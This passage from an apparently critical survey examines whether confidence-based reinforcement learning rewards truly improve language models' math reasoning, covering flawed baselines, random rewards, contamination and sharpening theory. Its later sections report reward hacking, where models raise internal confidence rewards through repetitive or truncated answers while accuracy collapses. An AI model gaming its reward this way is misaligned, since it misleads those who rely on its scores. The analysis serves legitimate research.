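The largest gains in the table come from the two lowest starting scores. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued in an online critique that such scores are often wrong. They compared the untrained models' scores in seven popular reinforcement learning papers, three of them about confidence rewards, with Qwen's official figures and with standardised evaluations. They found that most of the papers reported starting scores that were far too low. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model does under a proper evaluation. They suspected unsuitable answer formats, scripts that failed to find the answer in a response, poor sampling temperatures, tight length limits and prompts without worked examples.

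Chandak and colleagues used a baseline accuracy of about 64% for the untrained Qwen2.5-Math 7B on MATH500. With that baseline, RLSC's gain would be 8 points instead of 21, and TTRL's would be 20 instead of 34. But this assumes that better settings would have helped only the untrained model. Chandak and colleagues did not rerun the trained models, and they concede that some official scores came from prompts with worked examples, which may be unfair to models tested without them. Their critique shows that the published gains are unreliable, but it doesn't establish the correct ones.

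Base models are especially easy to underrate because they have learned to produce plausible text rather than to answer questions. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) describes a base model that continues a multiple-choice question with a wrong option and then explains why that option is wrong, as a textbook might. A script that takes the first letter as the answer counts this as a failure of reasoning.

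The Intuitor results show signs of the problem. Before Intuitor training, the 7B base model scored 55.3% on GSM8K, below the 3B model's 67.3%, and the newer Qwen3 14B scored 48.0%. The 1.5B model scored 0.2% because, Zhao and colleagues explain, it answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, while the 7B model solved the problem and then started on an unrelated one. Intuitor brought the 1.5B model to 71.1% on GSM8K and 53.0% on MATH500. In the RENT experiments, the Instruct version of the same model scored 74.5% and 54.8% before any training on confidence. So Intuitor raised the base model to roughly the level ordinary instruction training would have reached, which is useful where no instruction data exist but is not the same as improving its mathematics.

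The speed of the change supports the same conclusion. After 10 updates, the 3B model scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH500, slightly higher than its final scores. A model could learn to finish its answer and stop in 10 updates, but it is less likely to have learned much mathematics. This doesn't undermine the comparison with GRPO, which started from the same model and could make the same easy gains.

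Li and colleagues acknowledged the issue, writing that the untrained Qwen model "often fails to function properly" under direct evaluation. The revised paper by Prabhudesai and colleagues includes a control that rewards a response only for putting its answer in the required format. Averaged over their six models and five benchmarks, the scores are 39.9% untrained, 42.7% with the format reward and 45.6% with RENT. A reward that ignores both confidence and correctness therefore produces about half of RENT's gain.

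Even some of these baselines may be too low. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing should score 25%, yet five of the six untrained models scored less. The revision still describes the Math models as starting at or near zero, although its results show them starting at 74.4% and 83.4% on MATH500.

### Random and wrong rewards

An answer format is at least something to learn. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B on rewards that contained no useful information, or misleading information, and still saw large gains on MATH500:

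| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| Matching an incorrect label | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct format | 13.8 |

Training on the majority vote, which is TTRL's reward, raised accuracy by less than 6 points more than training on random rewards. A large gain with this model and benchmark is therefore almost no evidence that the reward is any good.

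The low starting score matters here too, since Shao and colleagues measured the untrained model at 49%. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, they reported that a meaningless prompt improved the same model's MATH500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. They concluded that researchers should test new rewards on models other than Qwen, because the spurious rewards often did nothing for Llama 3 (from Meta) or OLMo 2 (from the Allen Institute for AI).

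Random rewards can change a model in a consistent direction even though their advantages average out to zero. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to GRPO's clipping rule. Suppose the rule stops rewarding an increase once a token has become 1.2 times as probable. A token that starts at 0.1 reaches the limit at 0.12, but one that starts at 0.9 never reaches it, because its limit would be 1.08 and a probability cannot exceed 1. Clipping therefore limits increases for rare tokens more than for common ones, and over many updates the model does more of what it already tended to do. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, tends to reason in computer code without running it, and its answers are more often correct when it does.

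Oertell, Zhan and colleagues reproduced the drift in a much simpler setting, a choice between two actions with the same expected reward. REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method, did not show the drift, but GRPO came to favour whichever action had been more probable at the start. Random rewards are therefore an awkward control for confidence rewards. Both push the model towards what it already prefers, so if they give similar gains, those gains may come from strengthening existing preferences.

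Two groups directly compared confidence rewards with random ones. In the RENT paper, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which already followed instructions, with different rewards and averaged the scores over five benchmarks. Random and format rewards each gave 52.8%, Intuitor 55.5%, TTRL 55.9% and RENT 57.7%. The two confidence rewards, Intuitor and RENT, thus beat random rewards by 3 to 5 points. RENT's lead over TTRL comes entirely from the 30 AIME problems; TTRL is marginally ahead on the other four benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues found a much larger difference with the 3B base model, because random rewards severely damaged its performance. The effect of random rewards evidently varies with the model and the prompt, but confidence did better in both comparisons.

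### Contamination

Qwen's developers may also have trained their models on the MATH500 test problems and their solutions. If so, almost any reward that makes the model more decisive could help it recall them. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) makes this argument. Its experiments used random rewards, inverted rewards given only for wrong answers, and rewards for matching an incorrect majority answer. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have seen, only accurate rewards produced steady improvement.

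One of RLSC's own examples raises the suspicion. As Li and colleagues print it, the problem defines a function with a parameter $a$ and asks for the smallest $a$ at which its graph meets the line $y = 2017$ at least twice. No such $a$ exists. The trained model instead finds the largest $a$ for which the graph meets every horizontal line at least once, and gets 2, which the paper marks as correct. The paper may have misprinted the question, which would explain why the untrained model's response mentions both conditions. If it didn't, the model has supplied a familiar problem from memory.

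Contamination may not explain all of the accuracy gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) tested random rewards on training data that is not among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, though that list may be incomplete. It concludes that clipped training on random rewards mostly changes the model's entropy, and that a model with low entropy may have settled on a poor solution. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) defends the memorisation account and claims to locate the layers responsible. But to locate them, it counts every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which would include any that the model really learned to solve.

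Even clean benchmarks have a further problem. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* that training on a benchmark's training set gives nearly the same score as training directly on its test set, which leaves little room to separate a good method from a better one. They also found that models with strong scores did poorly when the type of problem, its difficulty or its premises changed. Intuitor's near-tie with GRPO on MATH500 is therefore weaker evidence, because two methods could tie there and differ elsewhere.

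### Llama, Mistral and OLMo

Results outside the Qwen family avoid most of these objections, and they are smaller.

| Model | Benchmark | Untrained | Confidence reward | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B SFT | MATH | 30.2% | 37.2% (Intuitor) | 37.4% (answer key) |
| OLMo 2 7B SFT | GSM8K | 69.1% | 71.0% (Intuitor) | 71.0% (answer key) |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | MATH | 43.6% | 47.6% (Intuitor) | 49.4% (answer key) |
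| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | GSM8K | 68.8% | 72.3% (Intuitor) | 71.4% (answer key) |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MATH500 | 49.6% | 54.8% (RENT) | 53.3% (format reward) |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | GSM8K | 38.1% | 49.2% (RENT) | 39.3% (format reward) |

The OLMo result is the most informative of these. OLMo's developers published its training data, so anyone can check whether the test questions are in it, and Zhao and colleagues chose the model partly for that reason. Shao and colleagues found that spurious rewards tend not to work on this family. OLMo's 7-point gain, almost equal to the gain from training with an answer key, is hard to explain unless the model's confidence carries some real information. RENT's 11-point gain on Mistral also stands out, because the format reward added only about 1 point and the test questions were separate from the training questions.

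The gains carried over less well to code. Llama 3.2 improved on LiveCodeBench from 10.6% to 13.4%, but OLMo rose only from 2.3% to 2.8% and got worse on CRUXEval-O with either reward. With Intuitor, the base version of Llama 3.2 3B started near zero accuracy on MATH and stayed there. Zhao and colleagues think this model had little exposure to the chat format, and that their method generally needs a model that is already competent in the domain.

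Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Mirage or Method?* after testing several surprising claims in this literature, including that rewards need not be accurate. Across model families and tasks, they found that many of the claims held only where the model could already solve the problems before training, given enough attempts. On tasks that were harder for the model, standard reinforcement learning with correct rewards still worked, but the methods behind the surprising claims mostly did not.

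### New solutions or more frequent old ones

Almost all the scores so far are a form of pass@1, the chance that a single response is right. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ responses is right. If a model solves a given question with probability $p$, and its attempts are independent,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

In practice one samples $n$ responses, counts the $c$ correct ones, and estimates

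$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is one minus the share of possible groups of $k$ responses that contain no correct answer. A benchmark's score is the average over its questions.

With a large $k$, pass@$k$ measures which problems a model can solve at all, and it can move in the opposite direction from pass@1, the usual measure. Suppose a test has two questions, and before training the model solves one 60% of the time and the other 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 32.5%, and its pass@64 is 98%, because in 64 attempts it will almost certainly get even the harder question right at least once. Training on confidence then makes the model give its most common answer every time. If that answer is right for the first question and wrong for the second, pass@1 rises to 50%, but pass@64 falls to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second question.

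Yue and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2025 for training with answer keys. The trained models solved more problems than the base models when given few attempts, but fewer when given many. Zhao and colleagues cite that work as raising an open question about their own method, and they do not measure pass@k for large $k$. The RENT and RLSC papers do not measure it either. Li and colleagues argue that single-answer accuracy is what matters in real life, where there is no room for trial and error. That is reasonable for users, but it doesn't show whether the model has learned anything from the training.

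Zuo and colleagues claim that TTRL takes a model past its initial upper limit, meaning the accuracy of the untrained model's majority vote. That vote supplies the training labels, and one might expect a model to be no more accurate than the labels it learns from, so passing the limit is a real result. But it does not show that the model can solve problems it could not solve before. In the example above, the untrained model's majority vote would score about 50% while its pass@64 was 98%, so the trained model could beat the vote by a wide margin using only solutions the untrained model could already find.

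The indirect evidence mostly suggests that training makes the model produce its existing solutions more often, rather than find new ones. During Intuitor's training, the responses to each question became more consistently right or consistently wrong, and the same happened under GRPO with an answer key. In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, entropy minimisation after reinforcement learning steadily lowered accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, averaged over 16 random seeds. The paper suggests that entropy minimisation had locked the model into a narrow set of overconfident outputs.

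In the same experiments, the reverse order worked better, and reinforcement learning still added accuracy after entropy minimisation. Zhao and colleagues found something similar. One pass of Intuitor followed by one of GRPO reached 67.2% on MATH500, against 64.4% for two passes of GRPO. So a short period of training on confidence leaves some of the variety that later training needs, and may even make good solutions easier to find when that training uses an answer key.

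A method that mainly makes a model's existing answers more frequent should do worst where the right answer is rare. Wu, Tan and colleagues report in *Beyond Majority Voting* that correct solutions to complex reasoning tasks are often in the minority, and that a majority-vote reward then trains the model away from them. No published comparison settles whether confidence rewards as a whole do more than make existing answers more frequent. Such a comparison would need to measure pass@k with a large $k$, before and after training, on questions the model cannot have seen.

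## Why can a model improve by reinforcing what it already believes?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that self-training can make a model's existing knowledge easier to reach, because a model may give a good response a higher probability than any other and yet almost never produce it. Training on confidence could therefore raise accuracy even if it mainly makes existing answers more frequent. A model that rewards itself gets no information from outside, and the data-processing inequality from information theory implies that processing what it already contains cannot create any. Huang, Block and colleagues use the term sharpening for any process that moves probability towards the responses a model itself scores highest. In their main analysis, the score is the log-probability of the whole response under the model before self-training.

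### Finding the likeliest response

Computing the probability of a given response only requires multiplying its token probabilities, but finding the most probable response is hard because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, can miss it. Suppose a response has two tokens, and the first is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, ten tokens are equally likely, so each full response has probability 0.06. After B, one token has probability 0.9, so that full response has probability 0.36. Greedy decoding picks A first and therefore produces a response one sixth as likely as the best one.

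Training can do this search in advance. Huang and colleagues call a model $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened if, on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts, it puts at least $1-\delta$ of its probability on the untrained model's most likely response. They also prove that greedy decoding finds any response with more than half the total probability, because each of its tokens then has a probability above one half given the tokens before it.

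### What the untrained model must already cover

The simplest method in their framework samples $N$ responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest probability, and fine-tunes the model on those. It works only if the likeliest response turns up among the samples. The coverage coefficient measures how hard that is:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^\star(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

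Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the untrained model and $y^\star(x)$ is its most likely response to prompt $x$. A response with probability $p$ takes $1/p$ samples on average to appear, so the coefficient is the expected number of samples needed to see the most likely response, averaged over prompts. A few prompts where that response has a low probability can account for most of the coefficient. If the probability is 0.5 on half the prompts and 0.01 on the other half, the coefficient is 51.

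Huang and colleagues show that fine-tuning on the selected responses produces an $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened model, with probability at least $1-\rho$, from a total number of samples of the order of

$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|/\rho)\,\log(1/\delta)}{\delta\,\epsilon^2}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could choose from. Doubling the coverage coefficient doubles the samples needed, and halving the share of failed prompts quadruples them. The proof assumes that one of the available models can reproduce the selected responses. A matching lower bound shows that, in the worst case and for a fixed $\delta$, no method that only samples responses and looks up their probabilities can do much better, although adjusting the number of samples to each prompt reduces the $1/\epsilon^2$ to $1/\epsilon$.

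The reinforcement learning version rewards a response's log-probability under the model as it was before this training, with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. The exact solution raises every response's probability to the power $1+1/\beta$ and rescales the results so they sum to 1. With $\beta=1$, a response that was 6 times as likely as another becomes 36 times as likely. This version needs a clear margin between the likeliest response and the next, because otherwise their rewards are nearly equal. But adding a bonus for exploring unfamiliar responses can remove the dependence on coverage, if the class of models has enough structure. Huang and colleagues' example is a simplified linear model, which they describe as stylised.

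The coverage requirement is hard to meet for long reasoning. If a model assigns probability 0.9 to each token of a particular 100-token response, that response will appear about once in 38,000 samples. Huang and colleagues relax the requirement by also accepting responses that are nearly as likely as the most likely one. Grouping responses by their final answer also helps, since an answer that 60% of responses share will almost always appear within a few samples.

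### Is the likeliest response right?

Sharpening raises accuracy only if the responses that a model scores highest also tend to be right. The guarantees above don't establish that, and Huang and colleagues tested it separately. Using Phi, Llama and Mistral models and GPT-3.5, they sampled 50 responses to each question from the model's probabilities and kept the most likely one. This beat a single sampled response for every combination of model and task. The results against greedy decoding were mixed. Every model improved on at least one task, but accuracy sometimes fell as the number of samples grew. Llama 3.2 3B was sometimes too weak for its probabilities to be a good guide to correctness, and GPT-3.5's most likely responses to GSM8K problems were short and left out useful reasoning.

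Correct responses also generally had higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones in every combination. But that comparison pools different questions, so choosing among 50 responses to the same question is a better test of what GRPO needs.

Fine-tuning on the selected responses improved accuracy over greedy decoding by a relative 19.2% for Phi-3.5 Mini on MATH, 12.5% on a set of logic puzzles, and 1.8% on GSM8K. These gains are probably near the upper end of what the method achieves, because Huang and colleagues trained only on combinations of model and task where selection had already worked well, and they reported the best checkpoint of each run.

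### Majority voting multiplies the odds

He and colleagues worked out what sharpening does when the reward is a majority vote. For a fixed reward $r$, the policy that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty has a well-known form:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\bigl(r(x,y)/\beta\bigr)$$

With a majority-vote reward of 1 or 0, this multiplies the probability of every majority response by $e^{1/\beta}$, leaves every other weight unchanged, and rescales them all to sum to 1. If $p$ is the majority answer's share of the probability, its new share is

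$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

One full update trains the policy to this optimum before the next vote, so it multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. He and colleagues then use the new policy as the reference, vote again, and repeat.

Suppose each update doubles the odds of the majority answer. If that answer starts with a share of 0.60, its odds rise from 1.5 to 3 and then to 6, so its share rises to 0.75 and then 0.86. This happens whether the answer is right or wrong. If it is wrong, a right answer that started at 0.30 falls to 0.30 / 1.6, or about 0.19, after the first update.

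| Full updates | Majority answer, right or wrong | Right answer, if the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 |

In the limit, the model always gives its initial majority answer, so its accuracy equals the share of problems on which that answer was right. For example, suppose the majority answer is right on six of ten problems, where the model gives it with probability 0.60, and wrong on the other four, where the model gives the right answer with probability 0.30. Accuracy is 48% before training, 52.5% after one full update, and 60% in the limit. This 12-point gain doesn't require the most common answer to change on any problem. If the majority answer is right on only four of the ten problems, accuracy falls from 42% to 40%. With these probabilities, training helps when the majority answer is right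 on more than three sevenths of the problems.

### Does the theorem describe real training?

He and colleagues state a theorem that is stronger than the derivation of a single update. Under several assumptions about how training proceeds, they claim that the majority answer's share converges geometrically to 1 at a rate of $e^{-1/\beta}$, meaning that the remaining gap shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at each step.

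One is that the derivation resets the reference policy to the current policy before every update. With the usual fixed reference, the optimum would shift probability toward the majority answer by only a limited amount. In the example above, that answer's probability would rise from 0.60 to 0.75 and stay there instead of reaching 1.

The difference is small at the values of $\beta$ that researchers use. A factor of 2 corresponds to $\beta \approx 1.44$, but *DeepSeekMath* uses $\beta = 0.04$, which gives a factor of $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion. With that factor, even against a fixed reference, an answer that started with probability 0.60 would leave less than one part in ten billion for the others, so the KL penalty hardly restrains a majority-vote reward.

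Real training also makes partial updates, since it takes one gradient step and then votes again. The main text assumes only that the majority answer's share rises each time, which isn't enough. A share that goes from 0.60 to 0.65, then 0.675, then 0.6875, rises forever without passing 0.70. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger assumption, that each step covers at least a fixed fraction $\eta_{\min}$ of the distance to the full update. Writing $\alpha$ for $e^{1/\beta}$ and $\eta_k$ for the fraction covered at step $k$, the remaining gap then follows

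$$1-p_{k+1} = (1-p_k)\left[1-\eta_k\,\frac{(\alpha-1)\,p_k}{1+(\alpha-1)\,p_k}\right]$$

The appendix bounds the bracket by its value at $p_k = 1$, where the gap shrinks fastest, so the inequality is in the wrong direction. For full updates with a factor of 2, the bound implies that the gap halves from 0.40 to 0.20, but it actually falls only to 0.25. Replacing $p_k$ with the starting share $p_0$ repairs the proof, because the share never falls. This gives a geometric rate that is slower when the majority answer starts out rare. The published rate of $e^{-1/\beta}$ is correct only for full updates as the share approaches 1.

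The assumption of a minimum $\eta_{\min}$ is harder to justify for GRPO, because groups whose answers all agree produce no update. When the majority answer's share is 0.99, a group of eight responses contains a different answer only about 8% of the time, and at 0.999, less than 1% of the time. Plain gradient steps therefore change the share less and less as it approaches 1, so it would still converge to 1, but more slowly than geometrically.

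He et al. checked the theorem by training on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The majority answer stayed the same throughout training on each problem, and its probability rose from between 7% and 15% at the start to between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 steps. This is good evidence that the model ends up almost deterministic, but the rate is irregular. On one problem, the remaining gap to 100% shrank by 83% between steps 15 and 20 and by 22% between steps 30 and 35.

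Another check approximated a full update by training on 1,024 problems for 1,024 gradient steps without renewing the votes. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum of 1, but accuracy on three competition benchmarks fell to zero. This drop resembles the collapse that can occur in long training. The theorem does not predict it because the theorem covers only the training problems.

### When the runner-up wins

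The theorem also assumes that the same answer wins every vote. This is reasonable with 1,024 rollouts but often fails with eight, although He and colleagues consider eight reasonably stable. If a model gives one answer 55% of the time and another 45%, the less likely answer wins 26% of votes among eight rollouts, and another 26% are ties. Each win trains the model towards the less likely answer, and a few in a row can make it the more likely one.

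Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how often this changes the outcome. When two answers start close together, the runner-up's chance of winning depends on the initial gap divided by the square root of the step size, so smaller steps make the leader more likely to win. In their worked example, with ten options and eight rollouts per vote, the runner-up won 30% of simulated runs. They also trained three language models on multiple-choice questions, where each answer is a single token. Once an answer had reached 95%, no other overtook it in any of the 1,792 cases they continued to follow.

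The experiments support the theorem's claim that training settles on one answer, but not that this answer must be the initial favourite. Final accuracy will equal the share of questions whose initial majority answer is right only when the leads are large or each vote counts many responses. Otherwise, a close second can overtake the initial favourite, which may correct a wrong answer or replace a right one. The calculation does not cover long reasoning, where thousands of different responses can end in the same answer.

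### Other confidence rewards

He and colleagues extend the argument to other internal rewards, but only with a proof sketch that leaves out self-certainty. The sketch relies on more probable responses always earning higher rewards. This holds for RLSC's whole-response probability but not for rewards that average over tokens. A 10-token response at 0.7 per token has a total probability of about 0.03, roughly a thousand times that of a 100-token response at 0.9 per token. Yet the longer response has a higher mean log-probability, so it earns a higher reward when the reward is based on that mean. Such a reward still reinforces a preference the model already has, but the result may not be the model's most likely response or its most common answer.

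### Training on one problem at a time

To see whether training corrects errors or entrenches them, He and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B Base separately on each of 25 randomly chosen MATH500 problems. The reward was mean log-probability, and each run made 100 passes over its problem with eight rollouts per pass. The greedy answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in its initial answer.

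On the two problems that improved, the greedy answer was wrong at first, but the highest-reward rollout was usually right. Greedy decoding had missed a response that the model scored higher, much as in the two-token example. On the problem that got worse, the highest-reward rollout alternated between right and wrong. Training on confidence can therefore correct an error on the same problem, but only if the score already favours a right response. The net gain here was one problem in 25.

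Another experiment is harder to reconcile with the theorem. He and colleagues took six problems on which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong and trained a fresh copy of the model on each. The model grew more confident in its wrong answers, but its greedy answers to two problems it had not trained on changed from wrong to right.

These were the same two problems that had improved when the model trained on them directly, so its confidence already favoured the right responses there. Almost any training that made the model more decisive might have been enough. He et al. could have tested that possibility with a random-reward control, but they report none for this experiment. They did find a similar effect on a larger scale. Training on 32 problems whose initial majority answers were almost all wrong still raised accuracy on two competition benchmarks.

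TTRL also exceeds the theorem's limit by beating the untrained model's majority vote. On MATH500, that vote was right 66.4% of the time for Qwen2.5-Math 7B, 18 points below the trained model's average accuracy. Better formatting alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

### How wrong votes can still help

One possible explanation is that all problems share the same weights. The theory of internal rewards treats each problem separately, as *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) also points out. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) measured the effect of this sharing in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own contribution to the update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The errors from wrong majority votes pointed in unrelated directions and largely cancelled, while the useful part of the update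 was common to many problems and added up. In the first training batch for Qwen3 4B, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer. They estimate that the majority-vote update still raised the chance of a correct response on 82% of these problems.

This fits the single-problem experiments reasonably well. With one problem per batch and 100 passes, nothing outweighs a wrong label, so the error grows. But if the harmful part of the update is specific to that problem, a smaller part may still help with others, which could explain why the model improved on the unseen problems.

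Wilson and colleagues do not claim that votes can fully replace answer keys. Training with the key still gave better final results on new problems, and they expect voting to fail where the model has the same misconception across many problems. The cancellation was also less complete for rewards that favour the same kind of response on every problem, including a reward for confident responses. The cancellation therefore helps explain the success of majority voting more than that of certainty scores.

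### Judging an answer instead of producing it

A model might also improve because it can recognise a good answer more easily than it can write one. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a training method on this idea in *Language Model Self-Improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation*. The model answers unlabelled questions, and a frozen copy of the model from before this training judges whether each answer is correct, with a reward of 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". For summaries, the copy scores each one from 1 to 10 instead. PPO then trains the model on these rewards, with a KL penalty.

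Unlike a majority vote, such a judge can favour an uncommon answer. In the earlier example, a wrong answer had a share of 0.60 and the right one 0.30. Suppose the judge approves a right answer with probability 0.7 and a wrong one with probability 0.4. If a reward of 1 again doubles a response's weight, each full update multiplies the right answer's odds by $2^{0.7-0.4}$, or about 1.23. The right answer's share passes one half on the fifth update, whereas a majority vote would drive it towards zero.

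The evidence that judging is easier comes mainly from CommonGen, a task of writing a sentence that uses a given set of words. Pang and colleagues had people check sentences written by FLAN-T5, a family of Google language models, and asked the same models whether the sentences met the requirements. *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the extended version, repeats the comparison. The last column of the table below adds the accuracy of a judge that gives every sentence the same verdict.

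| Model size | Correct sentences | Correct verdicts | Best constant verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780M | 27% | 42% | 73% (always "no") |
| 3B | 39% | 54% | 61% (always "no") |
| 11B | 60% | 66% | 60% (always "yes") |

A yes-or-no verdict is much more likely than a sentence to be right by luck. Pang and colleagues conclude that judging is easier than writing because the models' verdicts were more accurate than their sentences, but luck could explain some of that difference. The smallest model's verdicts were less accurate than a coin toss, and only the largest model did better than always giving whichever verdict was more often correct.

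The smaller judges may still have been useful, because a judge can improve the model if it approves right answers more often than wrong ones, even when its accuracy is low. The judge in the worked example does this, although it is right only 63% of the time and would be right 70% of the time if it always answered "no". Pang and colleagues do not report separate approval rates for right and wrong sentences. They did compare the model's choice between two summaries or translations with standard text-similarity scores, and found positive but weak correlations, between 0.16 and 0.29.

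The training results are more encouraging. On 12 reasoning tasks from BigBench-Hard, a collection of problems that language models find difficult, the 780M model's average accuracy rose from 31.2% to 37.1%. Training with the correct answers raised it to 43.9%, so self-judgement gave a little under half of that gain. Taking the most common of 40 answers from the model before this training gave 35.5%.

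However, some of this gain may not come from judging. On Web of Lies, a task with yes-or-no questions, the model improved from 43.6% to 52.9%, from below chance to slightly above it. Pang and colleagues also had the untrained model choose the best of several sampled answers by its own evaluation, and its average accuracy was only 28.4%, lower than its greedy accuracy. Sampled answers are usually worse than greedy ones, so the model may still have picked some of the better samples. But if judging were much easier than answering, selection should do better than this.

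After training on five tasks together, the model improved by an average of only 0.8 points on five tasks it hadn't trained on. The 2026 version adds results with newer models, including gains of 15% for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on GSM8K and 14% for a Qwen2.5 coding model on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

In all these experiments, the judge stayed frozen while the model it judged changed. Pang and colleagues froze the judge to keep training stable, and they left open how the model's ability to evaluate answers would change if the judge were updated too. Most confidence rewards have no frozen judge, because training changes the same weights that produce the reward.

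## Does confidence stay reliable as training continues?

Without a frozen judge, a score that separates good answers from bad ones at the start of training may stop doing so after a few hundred updates. He et al. tracked this by training Qwen3 1.7B Base twice on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 math problems, once with a majority-vote reward and once with a reward based on the answer key. By default, each step used 64 problems with eight rollouts each and no KL penalty. They tested the models on three sets of competition problems, sampling 32 responses to each problem.

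At first, training on the vote worked as well as training on the answer key, and at times better. Later, the internal reward kept rising while test accuracy fell. Reward accuracy, which is how often the vote gives a rollout the same reward as the key would, also fell. This is reward hacking, where a model earns more reward without getting better at the task. He et al. credit the SRT paper by Shafayat et al., *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), with an earlier analysis of the problem.

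### What a fall in reward accuracy means

Reward accuracy can fall even if the votes get no worse. When the majority answer is right, every rollout gets the reward that the answer key would give it. When the majority answer is wrong, only rollouts with some other wrong answer do. Suppose three of eight rollouts share a wrong answer, two are right, and the other three are wrong in different ways. The shared wrong answer wins the vote, and only the last three rollouts get the correct reward, so reward accuracy is 37.5%. If sharpening then moves all eight rollouts to the majority answer, the result of the vote stays the same but reward accuracy falls to zero.

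However, sharpening can explain only a limited fall in reward accuracy. When every group is unanimous, reward accuracy equals the share of problems whose majority answer is right. If training only entrenched the initial majority answers, that share would not change. In another run by He and colleagues, reward accuracy for Qwen2.5 1.5B fell almost to zero by step 200. Unless nearly all of the model's initial majority answers were wrong, training must have replaced some right ones with wrong ones. The sharpening theorem, which treats each problem separately, does not predict this.

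### Tuning delays the collapse

He et al. then varied four training settings, one at a time, for each of five rewards: majority vote, self-certainty, mean log-probability, negative token entropy and whole-response probability. Performance eventually declined in nearly every configuration. A longer run that combined the most stable settings also collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes over the data.

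With the majority vote, sampling temperatures of 0.6 and 0.8 made the model settle on its answers sooner, and vote accuracy became unstable. A temperature of 1.2 kept training stable for longer but lowered the peak. A KL penalty of 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. A coefficient that small does little to restrain a reward of 0 or 1.

The collapse came sooner with more rollouts per problem, even though more rollouts should make a vote more reliable. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts and within 220 steps with 16. With eight or fewer, it completed the full pass of about 270 steps without collapsing. He and colleagues suggest that a larger vote amplifies the majority answer more strongly, but the factor in their formula, $e^{1/\beta}$, doesn't depend on the number of rollouts. Another possible reason is that larger groups are less often unanimous. When the majority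 answer has a share of 0.99, a group of 32 contains a different answer about 28% of the time, compared with 8% for a group of eight. Larger groups would therefore keep changing the model after smaller ones had nearly stopped.

Mini-batch size had the largest effect. GRPO can split the 64 problems in a step into smaller batches and update the weights after each. With one problem per mini-batch, the model collapsed within 20 steps. He et al. attribute this to stale rewards, since the rewards stay fixed during a step while each update changes the model. But 20 such steps contain 1,280 updates, and the longest run lasted about 1,000 steps, presumably with one update each. The number of updates may therefore matter as much as the staleness.

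Self-certainty was an exception. It did not collapse at any number of rollouts, and mini-batch size hardly affected it, but it also brought little improvement. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by He and colleagues that performance rises and then falls under every internal reward, although one pass over the data may have been too short for the fall to appear.

### How each reward fails

The five rewards did not all fail in the same way:

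| Reward | Typical failure | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Slow loss of accuracy | Only the final answer counts, so no particular wording earns more |
| Self-certainty | Slow loss of accuracy | It pushes less hard than a reward for probability itself |
| Whole-response probability | Very short answers | Every extra token lowers the product |
| Mean log-probability and negative token entropy | Repetitive text | Predictable tokens raise the average |

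A confidence reward can favor repetition or short answers, depending on how it combines token probabilities. Suppose a response has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.80, and the model then adds 200 tokens of repetition, each with a probability of 0.99. The geometric mean probability per token rises from 0.80 to 0.89, so a reward based on mean log-probability favors the padding. The probability of the whole response falls with each added token, so using it as the reward discourages padding but also any useful reasoning that the model could skip.

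He and colleagues suggest that averaging log-probabilities over response length would probably reduce the bias towards short answers. But this turns whole-response probability into mean log-probability, which has the repetition problem instead.

Self-certainty is an average over tokens, so highly predictable repetition could raise it too. The slow decline in these runs may therefore reflect how hard or how long the models were trained. Other experiments with the same reward ended much worse.

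### Self-certainty can rise while accuracy falls to zero

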